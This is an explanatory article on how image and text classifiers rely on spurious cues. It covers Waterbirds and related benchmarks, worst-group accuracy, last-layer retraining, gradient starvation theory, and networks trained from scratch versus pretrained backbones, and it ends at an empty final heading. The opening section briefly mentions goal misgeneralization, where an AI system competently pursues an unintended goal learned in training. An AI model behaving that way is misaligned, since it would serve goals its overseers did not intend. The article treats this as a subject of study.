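# Training from scratch and pretrained backbones as models of reliance on spurious features

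## Background: spurious cues, core features and two ways to start training

A neural network that learns from labeled examples will pick up almost any pattern that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to what the labels mean. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that were trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. Such a token is a spurious cue, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. The state of the lungs is the core feature, the property that the label is supposed to depend on. A network that relies on the cue does well as long as the cue and the core feature agree. AI safety researchers study a broader failure of this kind, called goal misgeneralization, in which a system in new situations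 competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training data.

### Waterbirds

The standard test case is a set of doctored bird photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of a photograph collection and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to distinguish "waterbirds", which are seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from "landbirds", which are all other species. The bird is the core feature, and the background is the spurious cue because 95% of the training set's landbirds appear on land and 95% of its waterbirds on water. The counts in the first two columns below come from Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, and the last column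 follows from the definition of the groups.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Accuracy of a classifier that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 100% |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are conflict examples, in which the cue points to one label and the core feature to the other. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images are conflict examples. A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "landbird" for forest and "waterbird" for water therefore gets 4,555 training images (95%) right, but it gets every conflict example wrong.

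Average accuracy hides reliance on spurious features, and on Waterbirds it does so even at test time. Sagawa's team made the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they could split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. A classifier that uses only the background is right half the time on these sets. But the team weights each group by its share of the skewed training set when reporting average test accuracy, so this classifier still scores about 95%.

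Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest accuracy over the groups formed by combining label $y$ and cue $s$:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{(y,s)}\Pr\big(f(x)=y \,\big|\, y,s\big)$$

The background-only classifier has a WGA of 0%. Random guessing would give 50% on a two-label task, so a WGA far below that means the classifier is systematically wrong about some group. WGA does not show why, since a classifier that always answers "landbird" also scores 0% without using the background. Only the accuracies of the individual groups distinguish the two, because the background-only classifier fails on the conflict examples while the constant classifier fails on the waterbirds.

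The background is also a more reliable cue on land than on water. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.4% of training images with a land background show a landbird, while 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. The cue therefore misleads most strongly for waterbirds on land, which are also the rarest group.

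*MaskTune* (2022) documented two faults in the dataset. Some landbirds are labeled as waterbirds because of confusingly similar species names, and some background photographs already had birds in them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports three mislabeled species. After both faults were fixed, ordinary training reached a WGA of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa's team first reported. The fixes probably don't explain the whole gap, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% from ordinary training on the standard dataset. Still, differences of a few points between papers deserve little weight, especially since some recent work, including that of Hill and colleagues, keeps the original labels.

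### Three other benchmarks

In CelebA hair color, the task is to decide whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond, and the spurious cue is gender. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Gender is a much poorer substitute for the core feature than the background is in Waterbirds, because even among women, about three-quarters are not blond. A classifier given only gender could therefore do no better than always predicting "not blond", which is correct for 85% of the training set.

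In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The cue is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. In the training data, 76% of the examples with this cue are contradictions.

The task in WILDS-FMoW is to classify the building or land use in a satellite image as one of 62 types, with the region of the world treated as the cue. The dataset fits the usual pattern of a spurious cue badly. Izmailov and colleagues point out that its groups are regions, not combinations of region and label, and that the aim is to perform well in poorly represented regions rather than to ignore region. The test images are also several years newer than the training images. A low WGA on FMoW is therefore weaker evidence of reliance on a cue than a low WGA on Waterbirds.

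There is also reason to discount MultiNLI somewhat. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tested whether benchmarks whose cues add similar amounts of difficulty also rank correction methods similarly. Waterbirds and CelebA passed this test, but MultiNLI failed, and by their measure its cue adds almost nothing to the difficulty of the task.

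### Two parts of a network, two starting points

The networks in these experiments have two parts. A feature extractor $e$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $z=e(x)$, its features. In a ResNet-50, the usual image network for Waterbirds, the list has 2,048 entries. A final linear layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two labels the output amounts to one score,

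$$\text{score}(x)=w^\top z+b,$$

and the network answers "waterbird" if the score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. All the complicated processing happens in the extractor. The final layer only decides how much each feature counts.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

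$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the network's output for one example is from the correct label. The formula weights every image equally, regardless of its group or cues, so the 56 waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the total weight.

The formula doesn't specify the network's initial weights, either. In training from scratch, the experimenter sets them to random numbers, which is called random initialization, and the network has to learn everything about birds from the 4,795 Waterbirds images. The alternative is to start with a pretrained backbone, a network already trained on a large general dataset. For images, the dataset is usually ImageNet, which has more than a million labeled photographs. For text, the backbone is often BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. The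 experimenter gives the backbone a new final layer for the new labels, then either fine-tunes the network, which means continuing to train it on the target data, or freezes the extractor and trains only the final layer.

Izmailov and colleagues observe that almost all papers on Waterbirds and CelebA use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Published findings about how neural networks behave under spurious correlation therefore largely describe fine-tuned networks.

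### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which tests whether a network's failure on conflict examples comes from its features or its final layer. On Waterbirds, it works as follows.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the skewed training set.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the final layer.
3. Pass held-out images through the frozen extractor, save their features, and rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
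4. Balance the groups: keep every image from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. With the full validation set this gives four groups of 133, or 532 images.
5. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression, that is, choose $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad y_i\in\{-1,+1\}.$$

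6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced draws, average the weights, attach the averaged layer to the frozen extractor and measure WGA on the test set.

The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Without it, the fit could rely on chance patterns in the 532 images, because there are far more features than images. To choose the penalty strength $\lambda$, the experimenters fit on one half of the validation data, compare settings on the other half, and then refit on all of it.

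The balancing in step 4 makes the result usable as a measurement. In a balanced set, each background appears equally often with landbirds and waterbirds, so the background alone does not predict the type of bird. A classifier that scores well above 50% must be using information about the bird. Hill and colleagues use "last-layer retraining" for all methods that refit the final layer on held-out data, balanced or not, and "deep feature reweighting" for the balanced version. They also found that most of the gains in WGA from these methods come from the balancing rather than the retraining itself. Izmailov and colleagues use the same procedure to measure how well the features represent the cue, by fitting the new layer to predict the background instead of the bird.

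### What the score can and cannot show

A high WGA after retraining shows that the core feature is decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can read it from the network's features. It doesn't show that the original network used the core feature, because the new layer is a different classifier fitted to different data. Interpretability researchers met the same problem with probes, small classifiers that they train on a model's internal activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations. Erasing a property that a probe could read easily did not necessarily affect the model's predictions much. One explanation, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never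 accesses.

A high retraining score also does not show that training on the target data produced the feature. Belinkov notes that probes extract significant information even from networks with random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control on images with one handwritten digit above another. They trained a network on the top digits alone, 0s and 1s, then refitted its last layer to tell whether the bottom digit was a 7 or a 9, and got 92.5% accuracy. The original training had not required features of 7s and 9s. A retraining score therefore needs a baseline, ideally the score of the same network at its starting weights.

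Low scores are harder to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. The features may encode the bird in a nonlinear way that no weighted sum can recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes cases of this, in which nonlinear probes recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. The new layer may also fit badly because it has only 532 images to learn from.

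The linear test is still the right way to check whether a different linear final layer would have rescued this network. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) points out that a model with a linear final layer cannot use information encoded nonlinearly in the features that feed that layer. However, a low score is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the bird anywhere.

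### Missing or underweighted

A simplified network makes the two possible faults concrete. Suppose that the extractor produces just two features: $a\,c$, where $c$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $d\,s$, where $s$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The numbers $a\ge 0$ and $d>0$ are the strengths with which the extractor represents the bird and the background. The final layer adds them up with positive weights:

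$$\text{score}=w_c\,a\,c+w_s\,d\,s$$

On a conflict example, $c$ and $s$ have opposite signs, so the network errs whenever $w_s d>w_c a$. If $a=0$, the core feature is missing, so no choice of weights helps and retraining on balanced data does no better than chance. If $a$ is well above zero, the network errs because the final layer gives the background too much weight. Retraining can then set $w_s$ to zero and fix every error without changing the extractor.

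Real networks have thousands of noisy features, and $a$ can be small without being zero, so they fall somewhere between the two cases. Still, the additive picture is roughly right. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a trained network's outputs for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

Both faults produce high average accuracy, low WGA and errors concentrated on the conflict examples, so these results alone don't distinguish them. A better final layer is enough to fix an underweighted feature, but a missing feature requires further learning in the extractor. Which fault a network has depends partly on where its training began. A network trained from random weights has to learn the bird feature from a dataset where the background gives the right answer 95% of the time. A network pretrained on ImageNet may have a usable bird feature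 before it sees any Waterbirds images. How far does the starting point determine whether the core feature is missing or underweighted?

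## Training from scratch: when the core feature forms and when it does not

Whether a network trained from random weights learns the core feature depends on the dataset. On CelebA the network learns a good core feature but gives it too little weight, while on Waterbirds it learns almost no core feature. The scores below come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on these two image datasets, and from Izmailov and colleagues, who trained BERT from scratch on MultiNLI. Both teams then refitted the final layer on balanced held-out data.

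| Dataset | Training examples | WGA after ordinary training | WGA after last-layer retraining | Highest WGA possible without the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 6.9% | 53.9% | 50% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 39.8% | 85.0% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 26.0% | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The last column follows from arithmetic. A classifier with no information about the bird predicts "landbird" equally often for both kinds of bird on a given background. Its accuracies on the two kinds therefore add to 100%, so the lower one is at most 50%. With three labels, the lowest accuracy is at most one third.

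On CelebA, retraining adds 45 points and brings the network trained from scratch within about 3 points of a pretrained one. The gap is 39 points on Waterbirds and 28 on MultiNLI. Izmailov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared several starting points for a ResNet-50. Starting from random weights was uncompetitive on Waterbirds and FMoW, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA.

The FMoW result is weak evidence about spurious cues, but it shows that pretraining can help even when the target images hardly resemble the pretraining images, as with FMoW's satellite images and ImageNet's photographs. FMoW has about 77,000 training images for 62 labels, or roughly 1,240 per label, half the number per label in Waterbirds.

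The MultiNLI network learned more than the negation cue. Its average accuracy was 59.1%, while answering "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38% of the training set. Some of the difference may come from other shortcuts in the wording. The negation cue was still far easier to read from the network's features than the core feature. A linear classifier fitted to those features predicted whether a negation word was present with a WGA of 94.9%, compared with 83.6% for pretrained BERT after the same training.

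### How little a Waterbirds network learns about birds

A second set of Waterbirds results comes from Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, a method for finding out which features two training procedures use differently. Their from-scratch ResNet-50s averaged 63.6% on the test set with a WGA of 5.7%, and their pretrained ones averaged 89.1% with a WGA of 63.9%. (The main text gives the from-scratch average as 63.9%. That looks like a slip, since the appendix lists 63.9% as the pretrained WGA.)

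These averages count every test image equally, so they depend on the mix of birds in the test set. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the held-out images, according to the group counts in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022). A classifier that always answers "landbird" would therefore score 77.8%, about 14 points more than the from-scratch networks, while one that uses only the background would score 50%.

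A network that ignores the bird could produce both of the from-scratch scores. If a classifier labels 94.3% of images with a land background and 54.5% of those with a water background as "landbird", whatever the bird, its average accuracy is 63.6% and its accuracy on waterbirds on land is 5.7%. Other combinations of group accuracies also fit the two scores, so this doesn't prove that the networks ignored the bird, but the published scores contain no evidence that they used it.

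The networks didn't learn to use the background very well either. The from-scratch network of Kirichenko and colleagues averaged 88.0% accuracy when they weighted the groups by their share of the training data, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only the background. This is an early hint that networks trained from scratch do poorly on Waterbirds partly because they learn too little in general, and not only because they rely more on the background than on the bird.

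Last-layer retraining tests more directly whether the bird is decodable. The resulting WGA of 53.9% is above the 50% limit, so the features must carry some information about the bird, but very little. "Almost no core feature" is a fair description, with the usual reservations about low retraining scores. It does not describe from-scratch training in general, because the CelebA network reached 85.0% on the same test.

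### How an easy cue starves a hard feature

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features and ignore complex ones that predict the label equally well or better. A related idea, gradient starvation, explains how learning the simple feature can slow or stop the learning of the complex one.

Take again the simplified network with a bird feature of strength $a$ and a background feature of strength $d$, weighted by $w_c$ and $w_s$. The margin $m$ of an example is the score multiplied by the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$), so it is positive when the network is right. It equals $w_c a + w_s d$ when the bird and background agree and $w_c a - w_s d$ when they conflict. Under the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the strength with which an example pulls on the weights is

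$$\sigma(-m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

An example that the network gets badly wrong has a pull close to 1, and one that it gets right with confidence has a pull close to 0. Gradient descent moves the two final-layer weights in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=\frac{a}{n}\sum_{\text{all}}\sigma(-m_i),\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s}=\frac{d}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{agreeing}}\sigma(-m_i)-\sum_{\text{conflict}}\sigma(-m_i)\Big).$$

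Every image trains the model to rely on the bird feature, because the bird always matches the label. Images whose background also matches the label train it to rely on the background too, while images whose background conflicts with the label train it to rely on the background less.

The background nevertheless has an early advantage. $w_c$ grows at a rate proportional to $a$, and by the same reasoning $a$ grows at a rate proportional to $w_c$, so both grow slowly while they are near zero. A random extractor probably already responds differently to blue water and green forest, which would make $d$ larger than $a$ from the start.

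In Waterbirds, all margins start at zero, so each of the 4,795 images has a pull of 0.5, for a total of 2,398. Suppose the network then learns the background until it contributes a margin of 3, but learns nothing about the birds. The pull falls to 0.047 for each of the 4,555 agreeing images, a total of 216, and rises to 0.953 for each of the 240 conflict images, a total of 229.

The conflict images now slightly outweigh the rest, so the background weight has stopped growing. The two groups balance exactly at a margin of $\log(4555/240)\approx 2.94$. But the total pull toward the bird feature has fallen from 2,398 to 445, less than a fifth of what it was, and half of what remains comes from 240 images. A large network can also reduce the loss on those images by memorizing them one at a time, without having to learn anything that generalizes to other birds. Once it has memorized them, nothing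 holds the background weight back, so it grows again and the pull of the agreeing images shrinks further.

### What the theory adds

In the worked case, the bird feature is a single number, so the network doesn't have to build it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a network that does have to build its core feature. Their inputs are lists of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR), and neither entry predicts the label by itself. The third entry is the cue, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining entries are noise. They followed a two-layer network through ordinary training on the logistic loss.

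Early on, the weights for the cue and for the XOR rule both grow exponentially, but the additive boost to the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The cue is therefore far ahead at this stage, though it doesn't hold back the XOR rule. Later, the margins on the agreeing examples become large, and the growth of the core feature shrinks exponentially with those margins, which is the starvation effect from the worked case.

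The main theorem is that accuracy on the conflict examples then tends to zero as $d$ grows, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without a cue. The proof requires the share of conflict examples to shrink toward zero as $d$ grows. For a fixed share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and an idealized calculation for a single neuron.

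In that calculation, the cue settles at the same balance point as in the worked case, $\gamma^\star=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The core feature then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^\star$$

and eventually overtakes the cue. How long this takes depends heavily on $\lambda$. If the core feature starts at a size of 0.01, it overtakes the cue after about 18 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) when 5% of examples are conflict examples, 59 units when 1% are, and 404 units when 0.1% are. So suppression at a fixed share is a delay, though possibly a very long one.

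The simulations are consistent with this. With a large enough share of conflict examples, several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500. But each step used 5,000 fresh examples, so by then the network had trained on 2.5 million, more than 500 times the size of the Waterbirds training set. No example was repeated often enough for the network to memorize it.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel had earlier reached similar conclusions by experiment in *Complexity Matters* (2024). Their core features and cues were logical functions of adjustable complexity. One was parity, the product of several $\pm1$ inputs, which becomes much harder to learn as the number of inputs grows. Simpler cues and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature, and even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. Correlation strength made little difference up to a threshold, beyond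 which the delay rose sharply. With unlimited fresh data, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the cue agreed with it 99% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues also found that a network does not always learn the cue first and the core feature afterward. When they used staircase functions, which a network can learn one piece at a time, it learned parts of both at once. They consider these functions closer to real data than parity. Some correction methods stop training early and treat the network's mistakes as a list of conflict examples, but this list is unreliable if the network learns the cue and the core feature at the same time.

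*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under the neural tangent kernel approximation, the network learns the cue faster early in training. In this approximation the network's features stay essentially fixed and only their weighting changes, so the theorem supports the cue's early advantage but has little bearing on whether a missing feature ever forms.

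### Dominoes and colored digits

If starvation usually won, networks trained from scratch on strongly correlated data would lack the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a randomly initialized ResNet-20 on Dominoes, a family of datasets in which each image is a stack of two smaller ones. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the cue. The bottom half is the core feature, and comes in three versions:

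- a handwritten 7 or 9 (from the MNIST collection)
- a coat or a dress (from Fashion-MNIST)
- a car or a truck (from CIFAR-10)

The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. The team compared the worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining with that of a network trained on images with the top half blacked out.

At 95% and 99%, decoding accuracy for the core feature was close to the limit set by that comparison in all three versions. At 100%, the trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% in every version, as expected, since nothing in training penalizes using the cue. The core feature was still highly decodable for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks.

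At 100% correlation, the clothes score doesn't show that the network learned anything about clothes. The control, training on the top digits alone, gave 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for cars and trucks, about the same as training on the full images. Features learned for telling 0s from 1s are apparently good enough to separate coats from dresses. Training on the full images beat the control only in the digit version, with 99% against 92.5%. At 95% and 99% correlation, it beat the control in all three versions.

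The cars and trucks show suppression most clearly in these experiments. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the team held out 20% of the data, which leaves about 8,000 images across the two classes. Going from 100% to 99% correlation changes only about 80 of them, yet the core feature goes from barely decodable to almost as decodable as it can be. The amount of data is the same in both cases, so a lack of data can't explain the failure at 100%.

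Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar experiment with colored digits. A small network had to sort handwritten digits into five pairs (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), each with its own typical color.

| Agreement between color and label | WGA after ordinary training | WGA after last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
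| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Only the coloring changes between rows, so the decline in the last column measures how much the correlation harms the features. As the correlation rises to 95%, that column falls by about 3 points while ordinary WGA falls by more than half, so most of the damage up to that point is in how the features are weighted. At 99.5% and above, the features are clearly worse too. This experiment had no control like the one for Dominoes, so part of the 77.3% at full correlation may come from generic features that happen to suit digits.

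Earlier results had looked more pessimistic. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues introduced the idea of extreme simplicity bias, using Dominoes data on which networks relied entirely on the simple half of each image. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this study considered only 100% correlation and measured only the network's own accuracy. That accuracy doesn't show whether a network failed to learn the core feature or learned it without using it, so the two sets of results are compatible.

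The results of Hermann and Lampinen (2020) are harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. They did try to decode the features, at several correlation strengths, and found synthetic datasets on which networks failed to represent some predictive features. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases can be constructed, but argue that networks learn good core features in many practical cases. In their own results with cars and trucks at 100% correlation, networks did not learn good core features.

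### Scarce data or suppression by the cue

The remaining case is Waterbirds, where the core feature hardly forms even though the correlation is only 95%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set. The other possible explanation is starvation, and the group counts allow a rough estimate of how strong it should be on each benchmark.

A network that has fully learned how the cue predicts the labels, but has learned nothing about the core feature, gives each label a probability equal to its frequency on that background. On a background with $N_1$ waterbirds and $N_0$ landbirds, the remaining pull toward the core feature is $2N_1N_0/(N_1+N_0)$. The table compares this with the pull for a network that has learned only the overall frequency of each label. For MultiNLI, the pull of an example is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

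| Dataset | Pull when the network knows only label frequencies | Pull when it also knows the cue | Reduction due to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,709 | 424 | 75% |
| CelebA | 41,298 | 37,400 | 9% |
| MultiNLI | 137,450 | 133,110 | 3% |

A randomly initialized BERT probably fails to learn MultiNLI because 206,175 sentence pairs are too few to learn English from. The negation cue can hardly be the reason, since it removes only 3% of the pull toward the core feature. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that the cue adds almost nothing to the difficulty of MultiNLI. CelebA has a weak cue and plenty of data, so the good core feature learned there is little evidence of what would happen under a strong cue. Waterbirds has both problems, a strong cue and very few images.

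Training from random weights on the same number of images with balanced or blank backgrounds would separate them directly. Kirichenko and colleagues made both kinds of dataset, but trained on them starting from ImageNet weights.

They did run a smaller test that removes the cue. They retrained the whole network from scratch on balanced validation data, with at most 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. WGA was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. The background could not predict the label in this data, so the obvious explanation for the failure on Waterbirds is that a few hundred images are too few to learn the difference between landbirds and waterbirds. They are nearly enough to learn blond hair, which is not surprising because hair color is a simple visual property, while "landbird" covers everything from hummingbirds to crows. The test's weakness is its size, since the full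 Waterbirds training set is nine times larger.

A ResNet-50 can learn to recognize species from random weights with enough photographs. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) compared random and ImageNet starting weights on iNat2021, a large collection of species photographs. Random weights did slightly worse, but the gap closed on the full set of 2.7 million images, so the architecture is not the obstacle on Waterbirds.

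Scarce data is probably enough to explain most of the failure. The network also read the background poorly, which supports this explanation, since a network that merely preferred the cue should have learned it well. But scarce data and a strong cue also reinforce each other. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, a strong cue raises the number of examples needed to learn the core feature, so a training set that is barely large enough without the cue can be too small with it. Qiu and colleagues found that the delays they measured with unlimited data turned into worse overall performance when data was limited.

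### When the core feature forms

The first requirement is that a network trained from scratch would learn the core feature from the training set if the spurious cue were absent. Waterbirds probably doesn't meet this requirement, and MultiNLI almost certainly doesn't. If a network trained from scratch on either benchmark fails to learn the core feature, that is therefore poor evidence that spurious cues prevent networks from learning core features.

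The training set must also include some examples that the cue alone would get wrong. The number needed can be small, and about 80 such conflict images in 8,000 were enough for cars and trucks. It rises when the core feature is harder to learn or the cue is simpler, so there is no universal threshold. At 100% correlation between cue and label, the core feature forms reliably only if it is easy to learn or if features learned for the cue also happen to work for it.

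Finally, the network must not have an easier way to correct those mistakes, such as memorizing the examples. Memorization was impossible in the experiments with unlimited fresh data, which is one reason the network eventually came to rely on the core feature even at 99% correlation. On a fixed dataset, the network sees the same conflict examples repeatedly, so longer training helps only until it memorizes them.

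The learning rate may matter too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked individual neurons on colored digits. At a high learning rate, a neuron's reliance on color built up until a single large update reset it. The paper presumes that mistakes on conflict examples caused these updates. Neurons that responded mainly to the digit were more stable.

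A network that learns the core feature usually keeps the cue too. Qiu and colleagues found that the two were in largely separate groups of neurons, and that the final-layer weights on the cue's neurons remained stable after the network had learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same separation in their simulations. Because of this separation, last-layer retraining works on these networks, since the new layer can reduce the weight on one group without affecting the other. A network trained from scratch on enough data can therefore learn the core feature but give it too little weight, a fault researchers usually associate with pretrained backbones.

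## Pretrained backbones: an inherited feature and a misweighted final layer

A pretrained backbone can contain the core feature before it processes any target data. To measure how much of the feature it contains, Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer twice, once on the pretrained backbone and once after fine-tuning the backbone on the target dataset. The table gives their results for Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and a CelebA result from Kirichenko and colleagues.

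| Dataset | Backbone | Retrained WGA before fine-tuning | Retrained WGA after fine-tuning | Share already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% | 89% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | 94% | 94.3% | 99% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 73.1% | 88.3% | 60% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% | 10% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% | 2% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% | 51% |
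| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% | 55% |

The last column is a rough measure of how much of the core feature a backbone has before fine-tuning. Zero is the highest WGA possible without the core feature (50% with two labels, 33.3% with three), and 100% is the score after fine-tuning. On this scale, a ResNet-50 has about nine-tenths of its eventual bird feature before it is fine-tuned on Waterbirds, while BERT has a tenth or less of what it needs for MultiNLI.

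### Waterbirds and its overlap with ImageNet

The ResNet-50 in the first row was pretrained on standard ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning it on Waterbirds adds 3 to 5 points. The gain is a range because Izmailov's team reports 92.9% for the fine-tuned network in this comparison but an average of 91.1% over three runs elsewhere in the same paper. ConvNeXt Large is a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Fine-tuning it on Waterbirds adds 0.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs. An extra round of pretraining on standard ImageNet helped more, bringing the fine-tuned ConvNeXt Large to 97.2%.

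Izmailov and colleagues don't find the 94% surprising, since many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k. A backbone pretrained on those labels has already been trained to distinguish many of the same birds, so the new final layer only has to sort them into two categories. Standard ImageNet also has bird classes, including albatross, pelican and goldfinch.

They therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. A frozen ConvNeXt that had never trained on Waterbirds beat every earlier published result they knew of. A new training method has almost no room to show that it extracts better bird features from the 4,795 images, and its score may mostly reflect the backbone. The warning doesn't apply to experiments on how a final layer weights existing features.

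The overlap also makes backbones harder to compare. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. One pretrained on ImageNet-21k (another name for the 22,000-class version) had a WGA of 89.3% without any retraining. The same architecture pretrained on standard ImageNet had 44.6%. They attribute the gap to the size of the pretraining set, 12.8 million images against 1.3 million. But the larger set also covers more kinds of birds, and the two pretraining runs used different image augmentations, so size may not be the whole explanation.

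### Where the backbone brings less

On CelebA, a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 scores 73.1%, about 12 points less than the network Kirichenko's team trained on CelebA from random weights. Here the target data contribute more than ImageNet does. A much larger backbone narrows the gap. Izmailov's team got 88.3% from a ConvNeXt XLarge that had never trained on CelebA, against 92.2% for their best fine-tuned network. These are different networks, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

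The team included satellite images (FMoW) and chest X-rays because neither resembles ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning improved the retrained score of every backbone tested on both datasets. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue is a chest drain, which treats that condition. The X-ray dataset seems to contain no healthy patients with a drain, which makes it an awkward test of reliance on the cue. The team couldn't balance the groups and had to refit the final layer on all the validation data.

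Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier on BERT's features barely exceeds the 33.3% limit on MultiNLI, by 4 points for BERT-Base and 1 point for BERT-Large. Training the same architecture on MultiNLI from random weights also works poorly, as the previous section showed. Yet pretrained BERT-Base reaches 73.8% after five passes through the data. Pretraining evidently makes the core feature quick to learn, even though a linear classifier can't extract it beforehand.

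Kirichenko and colleagues ran an image experiment that separates a feature the backbone already has from one that forms quickly during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on balanced validation data, without using the skewed training set. Fitting only a final layer to the same data shows what was already readable from the pretrained backbone, so the difference between the two scores is what fine-tuning the feature extractor adds.

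| Dataset | Balanced images per fit | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 532 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| CelebA | 728 | 73.1% | 84.4% |

Adjusting the extractor helps very little on Waterbirds, but on CelebA a few hundred images are enough to improve the hair-color feature by 11 points.

The distinction matters because the cue is present during fine-tuning, so gradient starvation can slow the formation of a new feature, as it does in a network trained from scratch. A bird feature that was readable before fine-tuning doesn't have to form under those conditions. On MultiNLI the distinction is mostly theoretical because the negation cue is so weak.

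As with any low retraining score, BERT's starting scores don't prove that the information is absent. Fine-tuning may build the core feature, or it may only move it from earlier layers to where the final layer can use it. Either way, fine-tuning needed five passes or fewer to reach a nearly optimal retrained score on every dataset that Izmailov's team tested.

### Why the fine-tuned network still fails

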